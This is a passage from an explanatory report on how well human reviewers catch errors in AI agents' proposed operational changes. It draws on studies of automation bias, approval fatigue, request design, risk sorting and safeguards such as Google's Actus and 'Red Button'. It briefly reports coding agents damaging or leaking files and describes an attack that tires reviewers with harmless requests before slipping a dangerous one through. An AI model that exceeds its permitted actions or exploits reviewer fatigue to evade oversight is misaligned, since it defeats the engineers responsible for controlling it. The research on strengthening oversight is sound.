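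Physicians did much better in an experiment that closely resembles an approval gate, where a proposed change waits for a human decision. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and an actor playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. Physicians then saw an AI recommendation, which the researchers had invented, and said whether they would stop a machine from giving those doses automatically.

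The physicians stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. Festor and colleagues also give a figure of 92% for the unsafe recommendations, which includes cases where the physician asked for a second opinion without stopping the dose. Those requests would probably have led someone to stop it.

Several features of the experiment made the unsafe advice easier to catch. The doses were extremely high or low, and the physicians had already decided on their own. They were under no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the system on new patients. Even so, about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead unless a senior colleague intervened. Eye-tracking data for half the physicians showed that they looked more at the AI's screen when its advice was unsafe, but no more than usual at the chart or the monitor.

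People can miss an error even when they have everything they need to correct it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10, with a list stating which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw a version with four correct answers, for which the fair mark was 8, and others saw a version with one, for which it was 2. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and the other half that an AI had.

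Teachers who left the mark at 5 would have been 3 points off the fair mark. When the 5 was too low, teachers ended up about 1.4 points from the fair mark on average if they thought the 5 came from a colleague, and 1.6 if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the remaining error was 22% larger with the AI label. When the 5 was too high, the remaining error was almost 2 points, and the label made no significant difference.

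The AI label mattered less than the wrong mark itself. The evidence was complete and took seconds to check, but teachers removed only about half of the error when the mark was too low and less when it was too high. Every teacher saw a wrong mark, so the experiment doesn't give an acceptance rate. The incentive was also small, a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey. An engineer responsible for a live service has much more reason to check.

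In a smaller trial, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to different kinds of AI explanation or to none. Misleading explanations significantly reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. Their confidence also did not indicate whether their answers were right. The students had not yet begun clinical training, according to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, so they had little knowledge to help them resist a plausible error. A new engineer reviewing a fault in an unfamiliar service may be in a similar position.

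### The cost of rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also be too sceptical. Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first estimates, whether or not the AI was right. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated the quality of their own information. They put in less effort when the AI was confident. An engineer could likewise dismiss a correct diagnosis that conflicts with their own theory, and barely check a wrong one that the agent presents confidently.

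Rejecting a correct fix during an outage can be expensive. In the earlier example of an outage that costs $1,000 a minute, approving the right rollback gains $19,500 after costs, and approving a wrong one loses $3,500.

Suppose an engineer reviews 1,000 of these proposals, of which 900 are right, and errs at the same rates as the intensive-care physicians. The engineer stops 83 of the 100 wrong rollbacks, which saves about $290,000, but also stops 261 of the 900 right ones. If each of those outages lasts another 20 minutes, the company loses about $5.1 million. The review would pay for itself only if each wrong approval cost more than about $61,000, which is about the cost of an extra hour of outage.

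Engineers may well reject fewer good fixes than this. The physicians in Festor and colleagues' study chose widely varying doses for the same patient, so they could stop a safe recommendation because they would have treated the patient differently. Engineers disagree about remedies too, but one who would have preferred a restart may still approve a sensible rollback. The example still shows that a high catch rate can fail to justify the delays from rejecting good fixes when fixes take little effort and are easy to reverse. If a wrong change could delete customer data, stopping 83 of them might be worth all the delays.

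### When the pair does worse than the agent alone

The largest body of evidence combines both kinds of error. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared people working with AI against people alone, and against the better performer of people alone and AI alone. They measured the differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results.

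People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance below that of the AI alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as engineers do at an approval gate.

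Vaccaro and colleagues cite a research team that gave people an AI with 73% accuracy for two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when to trust the AI.

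Most of those experiments predate current AI systems, but a newer analysis finds much the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI by itself.

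If an agent diagnoses a company's incidents better than its on-call engineers do, these results suggest that giving engineers the final word on the diagnosis will make it less accurate on average. But few companies can know whether the agent or the engineer is better at diagnosing a particular incident. The first cause GPT-6.1 Sol named was correct in 87% of Bi and colleagues' test cases, but nobody gave engineers the same cases for comparison. The engineer who runs the payment service may also diagnose payment faults better than the agent but network faults worse.

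The meta-analyses also measure average performance, so they have the same weakness as the last column of the table of reviewers. A reviewer who blocks several good fixes and one disastrous change lowers the average but may save the company a lot of money. Approval also covers more than the diagnosis. An engineer who knows less than the agent about the cause may still know that a restart now would interrupt the monthly payroll run.

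### Experience, time pressure and responsibility

More experienced people rely on AI less. Rosbach and colleagues measured experts' reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate completely). The average was about 0.5, so the final estimate typically lay about halfway between the expert's own and the AI's. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. The resulting difference of 0.18 between the least and most experienced is substantial, but lower reliance helps only when the AI is wrong.

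Some experiments suggest that experienced people also reject advice more selectively. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections from photographs. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy overall but did not mislead the most experienced physicians, who still benefited from AI support. The least experienced physicians benefited most. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that a study of skin diagnosis published in August 2026 found clinicians more resistant to wrong AI guidance.

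Morey, Rayo and Woods write in AI Frontiers that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. In the simulated ward, senior physicians stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and junior physicians 79%, which is not a significant difference. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for seniors. Juniors either stopped or asked for a second opinion on 94% of unsafe recommendations, and seniors did so on 91%. An inexperienced reviewer who can easily consult a colleague may therefore be about as safe as an experienced one working alone.

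Engineers' comfort with technology may not help them either. In Goulas and colleagues' experiment, the AI label did the most damage among teachers who were younger, had higher degrees or rated their own technical skills highly. Some of the differences between these groups were uncertain, but they don't support the idea that people who know technology well are harder to fool.

Judging whether to trust an AI is also difficult in itself. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, ten physicians each decided whether to trust an AI's diagnoses in 20 cases. They judged correctly in 123 of the 200 cases (61.5%). When they did, their own diagnosis was right 54.5% of the time, compared with 20.8% when they didn't. Harder cases probably explain some of that difference, since they would make both the decision to trust the AI and the physician's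 own diagnosis less accurate.

Time pressure made errors larger in the pathology experiment but no more frequent. The experts judged half the images with a ten-second countdown. They let the AI overturn a correct answer 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. Their estimates in those cases were 28 percentage points from the truth with the countdown and 19 points without it. Reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. With only 38 cases, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in frequency. Rosbach and colleagues also note that earlier studies disagree about time pressure, and some found that people in a hurry rely on automation less.

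An on-call engineer faces a different kind of pressure. The engineer usually has no countdown and may have several minutes to check a proposal, but the outage gets more expensive every minute, colleagues may be waiting, and the alert may have arrived in the middle of the night. A test that gives people ten seconds to judge a tissue image can't show how someone would behave in that situation.

Companies often hope that making one person responsible for approval will make that person more careful. The teacher experiment offers only indirect evidence on this, because Goulas and colleagues didn't vary how accountable the teachers were. They asked teachers how responsible they thought the original grader was. When the mark was too low, teachers who saw the AI as more responsible tended to leave more of its error in place, and this accounted for nearly half of the effect of the AI label. The teachers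 answered after choosing their mark, so some may have been justifying their choice. An engineer who believes the vendor or the team that configured the agent has already taken responsibility for a diagnosis might also check it less.

In the simulated ward, the nurse tried three times to talk physicians out of their decision about an unsafe recommendation, but in 95% of cases they didn't change it. The two physicians who gave in and allowed the unsafe dose were both junior.

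### From the ward to the outage

These experiments tested two skills that an engineer needs when approving an agent's proposals. The physicians in Festor and colleagues' study had to recognise a dangerous action, and they usually did, because an extreme dose looks wrong to anyone who knows the normal range. The nurses and pathologists had to recognise a wrong reading of the evidence, and they often followed the AI even when they could do better alone. An engineer would probably object to a proposal to restart every payment server at once, but would much more easily approve a modest rollback of the wrong service.

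The experiments may also make wrong diagnoses look easier to catch than they are in operations. The teachers had a list that contradicted the wrong mark, and the physicians had a patient whose condition contradicted the dose. In operations, however, an agent often gets a diagnosis wrong because the evidence is misleading. In the inventory case from Bi and colleagues' comparison, an engineer who checked the wrong diagnosis against the cart service's logs would have found hundreds of refused connections that seemed to confirm it.

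Wrong advice was also unusually common. It made up a third of the recommendations in the simulated ward, and every teacher saw a wrong mark. An engineer whose agent is right nine times out of ten has less reason to doubt any one proposal. The physicians' 83% may therefore be closer to an upper limit than to the rate a company should expect from its on-call staff.

Unlike the participants in these experiments, engineers can run another query, ask the agent to test a rival explanation, or roll back a few servers and compare them with the rest. An engineer who approves the wrong change may also notice minutes later, when the alert doesn't clear, and many operational changes can be undone. A catch rate measured at the moment of approval would not count these later corrections. But this later check fails when the wrong change seems to work, as restarting the payment service would until its cache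 filled up again.

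## What helps a reviewer challenge an agent?

The best time to stop a misleading fix like that restart is before it runs. Whether an engineer does so depends partly on what the approval request shows, how many requests arrive, and whether engineers still practise finding faults themselves, all of which the organisation controls. Most of the evidence comes from people checking agents that browse the web or write code, so it applies to operations only indirectly.

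### Long records hide small errors

Agents usually show their work as a record of the steps they took. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in such records. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, who used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that carries out tasks in a web browser.

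In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. One task was to calculate what a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Participants found the record wordy and repetitive, and several checked only the final result.

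The second study tested three shorter displays on finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to the evidence, and a specification listing the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the specification. They also took longest with the specification, at about nine minutes for a wrong answer, compared with seven for the flowchart and five for the summary. Each display had its own tasks, which may explain some of these differences.

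People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A reviewer can make the same mistake when reading an operational agent's record. "Checked deployments, compared memory with last week, found a similar incident in January" describes a sensible investigation even if the agent misread one of the results.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that showed the requirements and assumptions next to the full record and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. They saw four with the original record and four with the new interface.

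| Measure | Original record | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time taken, when the participant found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, when the participant missed the error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Hedges' g again divides each difference by the spread of individual results. The two times differ by 41 seconds, and individual times typically varied by about 62 seconds, which gives −0.67. Correcting for sample size changes this to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

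In a sample this small, even a large g can arise by chance. The 95% confidence intervals run from −1.54 to 0.12 for the time and from −0.52 to 0.94 for accuracy, so the interface may have changed neither. Only the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence excludes zero, and it does so narrowly (0.01 to 1.88).

Participants made two more correct judgements out of 48 with the new interface, but the published averages imply that they caught no more errors. They missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. They improved only on the right answers, rejecting two with the original record and none with the new interface.

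Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that green check marks made people too confident. The researchers had prepared the marks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met also got a check mark. An approval screen that displays "root cause confirmed" based only on the agent's account would have the same flaw.

### Two requests for the same rollback

These studies suggest that a request should draw attention to the points where the agent could be wrong. Here is an invented request from the payment-service incident that fails to do this:

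> Payment service: memory at 92%, latency above target. Metrics, logs and deployments analysed. Likely root cause: resource pressure due to recent changes or increased load. Recommended action: roll back the payment service. Confidence: high. Approve or deny?

The proposed rollback is right, but the engineer can't tell that from the request. It names two causes with different remedies, gives no times and doesn't say which version would return. A stronger request could look like this:

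| Part | Text of the request |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Return 10 of the 20 payment servers from release 8.4 to 8.3, and restart the other 10 on 8.4. |
| Observed facts, each linked to its data | Release 8.4 reached all servers at 13:10. Memory had stayed near 55% all week. It began to climb at 13:12 and reached 92% at 14:05. Customers are placing orders at the usual rate for this hour. |
| Inference | Release 8.4 keeps data in memory without removing it. The agent has not inspected the code or the contents of memory. |
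| Rival causes | Traffic surge: unlikely, because orders are normal. Slow database: unlikely, because average query time has not changed. Checkout's retries: they began at 13:50, so they did not start the problem, but they may prolong it. |
| Evidence against the inference | Two servers on release 8.4 are at only 60%. The agent has found no explanation. |
| Exact effect | Servers stop two at a time, for 40 seconds each. Capacity falls by 10% for about 7 minutes. The rollback removes a fix for duplicate refunds from 10 servers. |
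| What would prove this wrong | After 10 minutes, memory on the restarted servers should have risen about 7 points more than on the others. If both groups rise equally, release 8.4 is not the cause. |
| Undo | Reinstall 8.4 on the 10 servers, which takes about 4 minutes. |
| Choices | Approve, reject, ask for another check, or take over. |

The engineer can now challenge the proposal using what she knows. She may know that a colleague restarted those two servers half an hour ago, which would explain their lower readings and strengthen the diagnosis, since their memory use must have climbed again. Or she may know that a large batch of refunds runs at 14:30 and reject the rollback even though the diagnosis is right. Restarting half the servers also means service should recover everywhere for now, while the comparison shows whether the release was to blame.

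At Google, the system that investigates alerts before a person sees them links every finding to its source data, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues.

The agent's own description isn't good enough for the row on effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have. In 31 of them, the approval request didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code that file contains. In operations, this row could use the dry run's output instead of the agent's description.

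Nobody has tested the stronger request as a whole. Reading it takes about a minute, which costs $1,000 in the earlier outage example. A team might therefore use the full version only for changes that are hard to reverse, and show just the proposal, its effect and the undo step for a routine restart.

### Asking the engineer first

A request could also hide the agent's diagnosis until the engineer has named a likely cause. Designs that make people think before they accept an answer are called cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three of them on 199 people, who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographed meals. In one design, participants chose first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click to see it. The researchers made the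 simulated AI misidentify the ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

On those questions, participants picked the right ingredient 8% of the time when the suggestion and an explanation appeared at once, and 27% of the time with a forcing design. The share who followed the wrong suggestion fell from 64% to 48%. People without AI were right 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The forcing-design results combine three designs that did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than the other two.

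Forcing also seems to make people reject good advice. Across all questions, participants were right 57% of the time with a forcing design and 56% without one. They did 19 points better on the wrong suggestions, which implies they did about 5 points worse on the right ones, although this estimate is uncertain. If the same effects held for an agent that is right nine times out of ten, a team reviewing 1,000 proposals would catch 19 more wrong ones but reject 45 more right ones. That could be worthwhile for changes that might delete data, but not for restarts.

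Forming a view before seeing the agent's proposal may not help an engineer who is unsure of that view. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which 27 people answered a reasoning question and then saw that the AI disagreed. They switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 35.9% when it was highest. Some of those switches corrected mistakes, but an engineer facing an unfamiliar fault in the middle of the night will probably have only a tentative theory and give it up easily.

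AI advice makes people less likely to admit they don't know, even when that is the honest answer. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to advice almost eliminated participants' willingness to withhold judgement, even though the advice was usually wrong. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, people asked for advice less often, withheld judgement somewhat more and gave more accurate answers, but advice still made them much less willing to withhold judgement. This is a reason to add an "ask for another check" button, since an engineer who is unsure can't express that by choosing Approve or Deny.

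Another idea is to ask the reviewer pointed questions about the agent's plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group answered questions about what each step assumed, a second answered questions about what would change if a step were different, a third answered both kinds, and a fourth got no questions. People asked only about assumptions accepted flawed work significantly less often than those asked only the what-if questions, but not significantly less often than those who got no questions.

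A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, ranked the four groups for accuracy in the reverse order. It also reversed the finding about which tasks were harder, so the reversal may be a coding error that swapped right and wrong answers. Either way, this is weak evidence for adding questions to an approval screen. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, which suggests that engineers' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a design.

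### When requests outnumber attention

Every question and extra row uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as the point where people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that measured how often 1,053 paid testers rejected a dangerous command. Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask permission before it runs a command. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command. The displayed text was false, so approving the request did no harm. The testers rejected the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

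Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing most requests with automatic checks, and the testers had no systems of their own at risk. An engineer responsible for a live payment service would probably be more careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Users may reject a plan because they want something different, not because they found an error. But the gap suggests that people engage more with one decision about a whole piece of work than with many small ones. An operational agent could likewise ask for approval of a 12-command mitigation plan as a whole instead of asking about each command.

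Too many requests can also lead people to switch approval off. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed. In 80 of those 105, the user had let actions go ahead automatically, so a system may include an approval step that its users have disabled. Some of these 80 are also among the 31 with uninformative requests. The reports can't show how often approval prevents damage, because people rarely write about a bad command they stopped.

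Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent work on a protected layer that holds back its file changes until the user has reviewed them as a batch. On 112 routine tasks, their prototype needed fewer user decisions and matched the usual success rate of 99%. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three were still being held for the user's review. An operations team could hold back configuration changes in this way, but not a restart, which takes effect at once.

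*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the wider problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before any visible failure. Operations teams could reach that point quickly. If agents proposed a change for one in 20 of the 4,100 daily events in Cisco's survey, engineers would get 205 requests a day, or about 68 per eight-hour shift, though they would still have more time between requests than Anthropic's testers had.

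*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to show how extra review can make a system less safe. In one version, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. The reviewer's catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%, after 65 requests. If the software sends the reviewer all 125 actions in the data set, 57% of the dangerous ones get through, compared with 42% if it sends only the 64% of actions it rates as riskiest.

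This result comes from a simulation with no human participants, and it follows from the fatigue curve that Turan assumed. The simulated reviewer also never takes a break. But the same logic applies to any reviewer who gets much worse with volume. An attacker could trigger a stream of harmless requests to tire the reviewer before sending the dangerous one. In the simulation, 50 harmless actions were enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. A large outage that sets off many agents at once could have the same effect.

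### What better sorting can and can't do

Sending a reviewer fewer requests helps only if they include enough of the harmful ones. Suppose agents make 500 requests in a month, 5 of them harmful, and a tired reviewer catches 30% of the harmful ones. On average, 3.5 harmful changes run. The team then sends the reviewer only the 50 riskiest requests and lets the other 450 run automatically. If those 50 include 4 of the 5 harmful requests, and the reviewer now catches 80% of them, the reviewer misses 0.8 on average. Adding the harmful request that ran without review brings the average to 1.8.

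| Arrangement | Harmful requests reviewed | Share of them caught | Harmful changes that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 500 | 5 | 30% | 3.5 |
| Review 50, good sorting | 4 | 80% | 1.8 |
| Review 50, weak sorting | 2 | 80% | 3.4 |
| Review 50, poor sorting | 1 | 80% | 4.2 |
| Review 50, good sorting but no better attention | 4 | 30% | 3.8 |

Let s be the share of harmful requests that the software sends to the reviewer. Sorting reduces the number of harmful changes that run if

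s × (catch rate with few requests) > (catch rate with all requests)

In this example, s must exceed 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. Two harmful requests out of five (40%) are just enough, but one (20%) is worse than no sorting.

Reviewers need requests that are easier to judge as well as a shorter queue, because sorting errors can easily cancel the gain from keeping reviewers alert. In Anthropic's results, testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions. Suppose better sorting kept every reviewer that alert but failed to send them a fifth of the dangerous commands. The team would catch 0.8 × 17%, or 13.6%, the same share the testers caught when they saw everything.

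Requests from operational agents are particularly hard to sort by risk because software can estimate the size of a change more easily than the quality of a diagnosis. A modest rollback of the wrong service might therefore pass as low-risk. The team can also review a random sample of the requests the software let through to look for such mistakes. But if only one of the 450 requests is harmful, a sample of 20 has about a 4% chance of including it, so the team would need many months of samples.

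The sorting software can also overwhelm the reviewers it was supposed to protect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that even a low rate of false alarms can do this when nearly all actions are harmless. If agents make 10,000 requests and the software wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, reviewers get about 500 false alarms. The same work recommends setting a limit on the queue in advance, but notes that its author has not measured the expected benefit for reviewers' attention.

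Sorting also changes what reviewers expect. In the example, harmful requests rise from 1% of the queue to 8%. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* similarly warns in its introduction that when software sorts mammograms by risk, a higher proportion of cancers may unconsciously shift the point at which a radiologist flags an image. A more suspicious engineer might catch more harmful changes but also block more good fixes.

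### Do engineers still need to diagnose faults themselves?

Automation sorts incidents as well as requests, and it leaves people the ones it can't solve. Bainbridge made this argument about industrial control room operators in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. When the operator has to take over, something unusual has usually gone wrong, so the job demands more skill than normal. But the operator has had less practice, and rarely used knowledge is harder to recall.

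If 12 engineers share 240 incidents a year, each handles 20. If an agent then resolves 90% of them, each engineer handles only two, both too difficult for the agent. This is hardest on new engineers, because they never worked through the easy ones. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. The engineers who review agents today mostly learned by handling incidents themselves.

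Engineers who take over from an agent also lack a sense of what the system is doing. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An on-call engineer who takes over during an outage doesn't have that time. A full history of the agent's investigation helps, but the engineer still has to read it while the service is down.

Approving proposals may not maintain the skills a reviewer needs to challenge an agent. Bainbridge notes that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets no practice in thinking the problem through. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't necessarily make them pay attention, since they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers could similarly tick a box labelled "I have checked the evidence" without checking it.

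Google takes the opposite view of manual work. Papapanagiotou and colleagues oppose preserving manual skills that don't scale, and they make a similar argument about code. They expect four to ten times as much code to review. Checking all of it line by line would exhaust reviewers and lead to rubber-stamping, so they want people to review designs and policies before an agent writes the code.

Engineers who review an agent's work still need to know how to diagnose faults, even if few companies need someone who can move traffic between data centres by typing commands from memory. Bainbridge distinguishes this knowledge from manual skills, and Google's system depends on it. AI Operator hands over incidents whose root cause it can't identify, and human experts verify the reference answers that Google uses to judge its agents. An engineer who could no longer diagnose a failure would struggle to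 do either job.

Expertise also gives some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which radiologists saw wrong AI suggestions about mammograms. Very experienced radiologists still rated 45.5% of the images correctly, compared with 19.8% for inexperienced ones. The experienced group had learned to read mammograms without relying on the AI, but engineers who always start from an agent's diagnosis may not develop the same resistance.

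### Drills and planted errors

If real incidents no longer provide enough practice, teams can schedule it. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator. Operators can learn how a process normally behaves even from a primitive simulator. But nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general strategies rather than fixed responses. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most investment in training people.

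Incident responders give much the same advice today. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response*, which reports on a discussion among people from Uptime Labs, Chime and Rootly, recommends simulations, tabletop exercises, game days (rehearsals of an outage) and chaos engineering, in which a team breaks parts of its own system on purpose. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes that people regularly do their underlying task without AI, take enforced breaks and rotate between duties.

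Neither work measures whether such exercises improve the review of agents' proposals. The support for them comes mainly from older findings about practice and from examples like the engineer in Huang and colleagues' study who learned from a misdiagnosed outage. A team could test the exercises by randomly assigning engineers to two groups, giving only one group monthly drills, and then replaying old incidents to both, with some wrong diagnoses included. It could then compare how many wrong diagnoses each group caught and how many right ones each accepted.

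Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's output. A reviewer who misses one could take a break, switch duties or get more training. Anthropic's experiment shows that a company can do this safely. Anthropic changed only the displayed text, so it could measure the catch rate without endangering any system. The experiment didn't test whether planted errors make people more vigilant.

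Approval records look the same whether an engineer reviewed a change carefully or approved it without reading. Operations teams could use planted errors to tell the difference. If 20 engineers each received one planted error a month, the team would have 60 results after three months. If the engineers caught 30, the estimated catch rate would be 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 37% to 63%. That is precise enough to distinguish a careful team from one that approves everything, but three results each are too few to rank individual engineers.

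Bainbridge warns against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling engineers about each planted error straight after the test might limit this loss of trust. Mitchell and colleagues add that monitoring engineers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to evaluate staff.

Planting an error during a real outage could also delay the repair. Drills avoid this, but engineers in a drill expect trouble, so they will probably catch more errors than they would on an ordinary night. A team could get a more realistic catch rate by planting errors in routine requests when there is no outage and a few minutes' delay does little harm.

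## When may an agent act without approval?

A team that measures how many of an agent's harmful proposals its engineers catch may find that they miss half. Other safeguards then have to stop the proposals that engineers miss, and these safeguards matter even more when nobody reviews a change. The best ones apply to every change, regardless of who requests or approves it.

### One request to move traffic

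Suppose a service runs in five cells, which are separate groups of servers, and one cell starts returning errors. Google's AI Operator investigates, attributes the errors to a fault in that cell and proposes to drain it. Draining removes the cell from the load balancer's list so that its traffic goes to the other four. AI Operator can't run the command itself, so it has to send a request to Actus, the separate component that checks and carries out changes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe the safeguards that apply to such a request.

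AI Operator makes the request under its own identity. It has no standing access to production and receives only the permissions it needs for the task. If agents used their developers' credentials, a single bad prompt could bring down serving infrastructure worldwide. A separate identity also lets Google trace every change to the agent that made it.

The agent can choose only from a list of approved tools. Actus fills in the parameters and turns the request into an exact plan. It then confirms that the drain relates to an open incident and doesn't conflict with another action, and does a dry run.

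The agent also needs capacity and rate limits. Suppose each of the five cells can serve 10,000 requests a second. At night, when the whole service receives 15,000, four cells can handle the traffic if the agent drains the fifth. At an evening peak of 42,000, those four would receive 2,000 more than they can serve, so the software should refuse the drain. The capacity limit alone would still let the agent drain three cells at night. If the agent mistook one network fault for five broken cells, a limit of one drain every 30 minutes would give engineers half an hour to investigate before it could drain a second cell.

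If a new release is halfway through its rollout in a neighbouring cell, or other incidents are open, Google's risk score for the drain may be too high for the agent to act alone. Actus then asks an engineer to approve the drain.

After the drain, Actus checks whether the operation succeeded, and AI Operator waits to see whether the alert clears. Engineers can also use what Google calls a "Red Button" to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones or withdraw all agents' permission to act without approval.

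These safeguards stop unsafe actions but don't test the diagnosis. Suppose the cell was healthy and one customer's malformed requests were crashing its servers. The drain could pass every check, because there is an open incident and enough spare capacity, but it would send the malformed requests to the other cells and crash their servers too. Checking the outcome would reveal the failure only after more customers had suffered.

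An action can work even if nobody knows what caused the problem. *Deoxys*, a 2024 paper on unhealthy machines in cloud data centres, notes that finding a root cause can take hours or days, which is too long to leave customers waiting. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of moving work off a faulty machine without knowing which part is broken. A team deciding whether an agent may act alone therefore needs to know how often the action helps and how often it does harm, and a diagnosis score doesn't measure either.

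### What each kind of test can justify

Zhao and colleagues grade the evidence for an operational system from E0 to E4.

| Grade | Source of evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | A concept or untested design | The design is feasible | Whether it works |
| E1 | A benchmark, including deliberate faults | One method is more accurate than another | How it handles natural failures |
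| E2 | A replay of past production incidents | How it handles a realistic mix of incidents | How it would do without hindsight |
| E3 | A deployment, user study or shadow mode | People use it | Whether outcomes improve |
| E4 | A controlled comparison in production | Its effect on recovery and harm | Its effect outside the conditions tested |

An evidence grade applies only to the part of a system that someone tested. If a company runs a data collector in production but tests the diagnosis on saved incidents, the diagnosis has only offline evidence. Twelve of the 22 systems that Zhao and colleagues audited have E3 evidence, but most of it concerns advice or investigation.

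Zhao and colleagues also arrange tests on a ladder. An agent that might roll back the shop's payment service would climb it like this:

1. Static data: the agent reads saved telemetry and names the faulty release.
2. Replay: it works through the shop's past incidents.
3. Sandbox: it rolls back a test copy of the shop, and the team sees whether the copy recovers.
4. Shadow mode: it investigates live incidents and records what it would do, while engineers make the changes.
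5. Canary production: it makes small, reversible changes to the live service.

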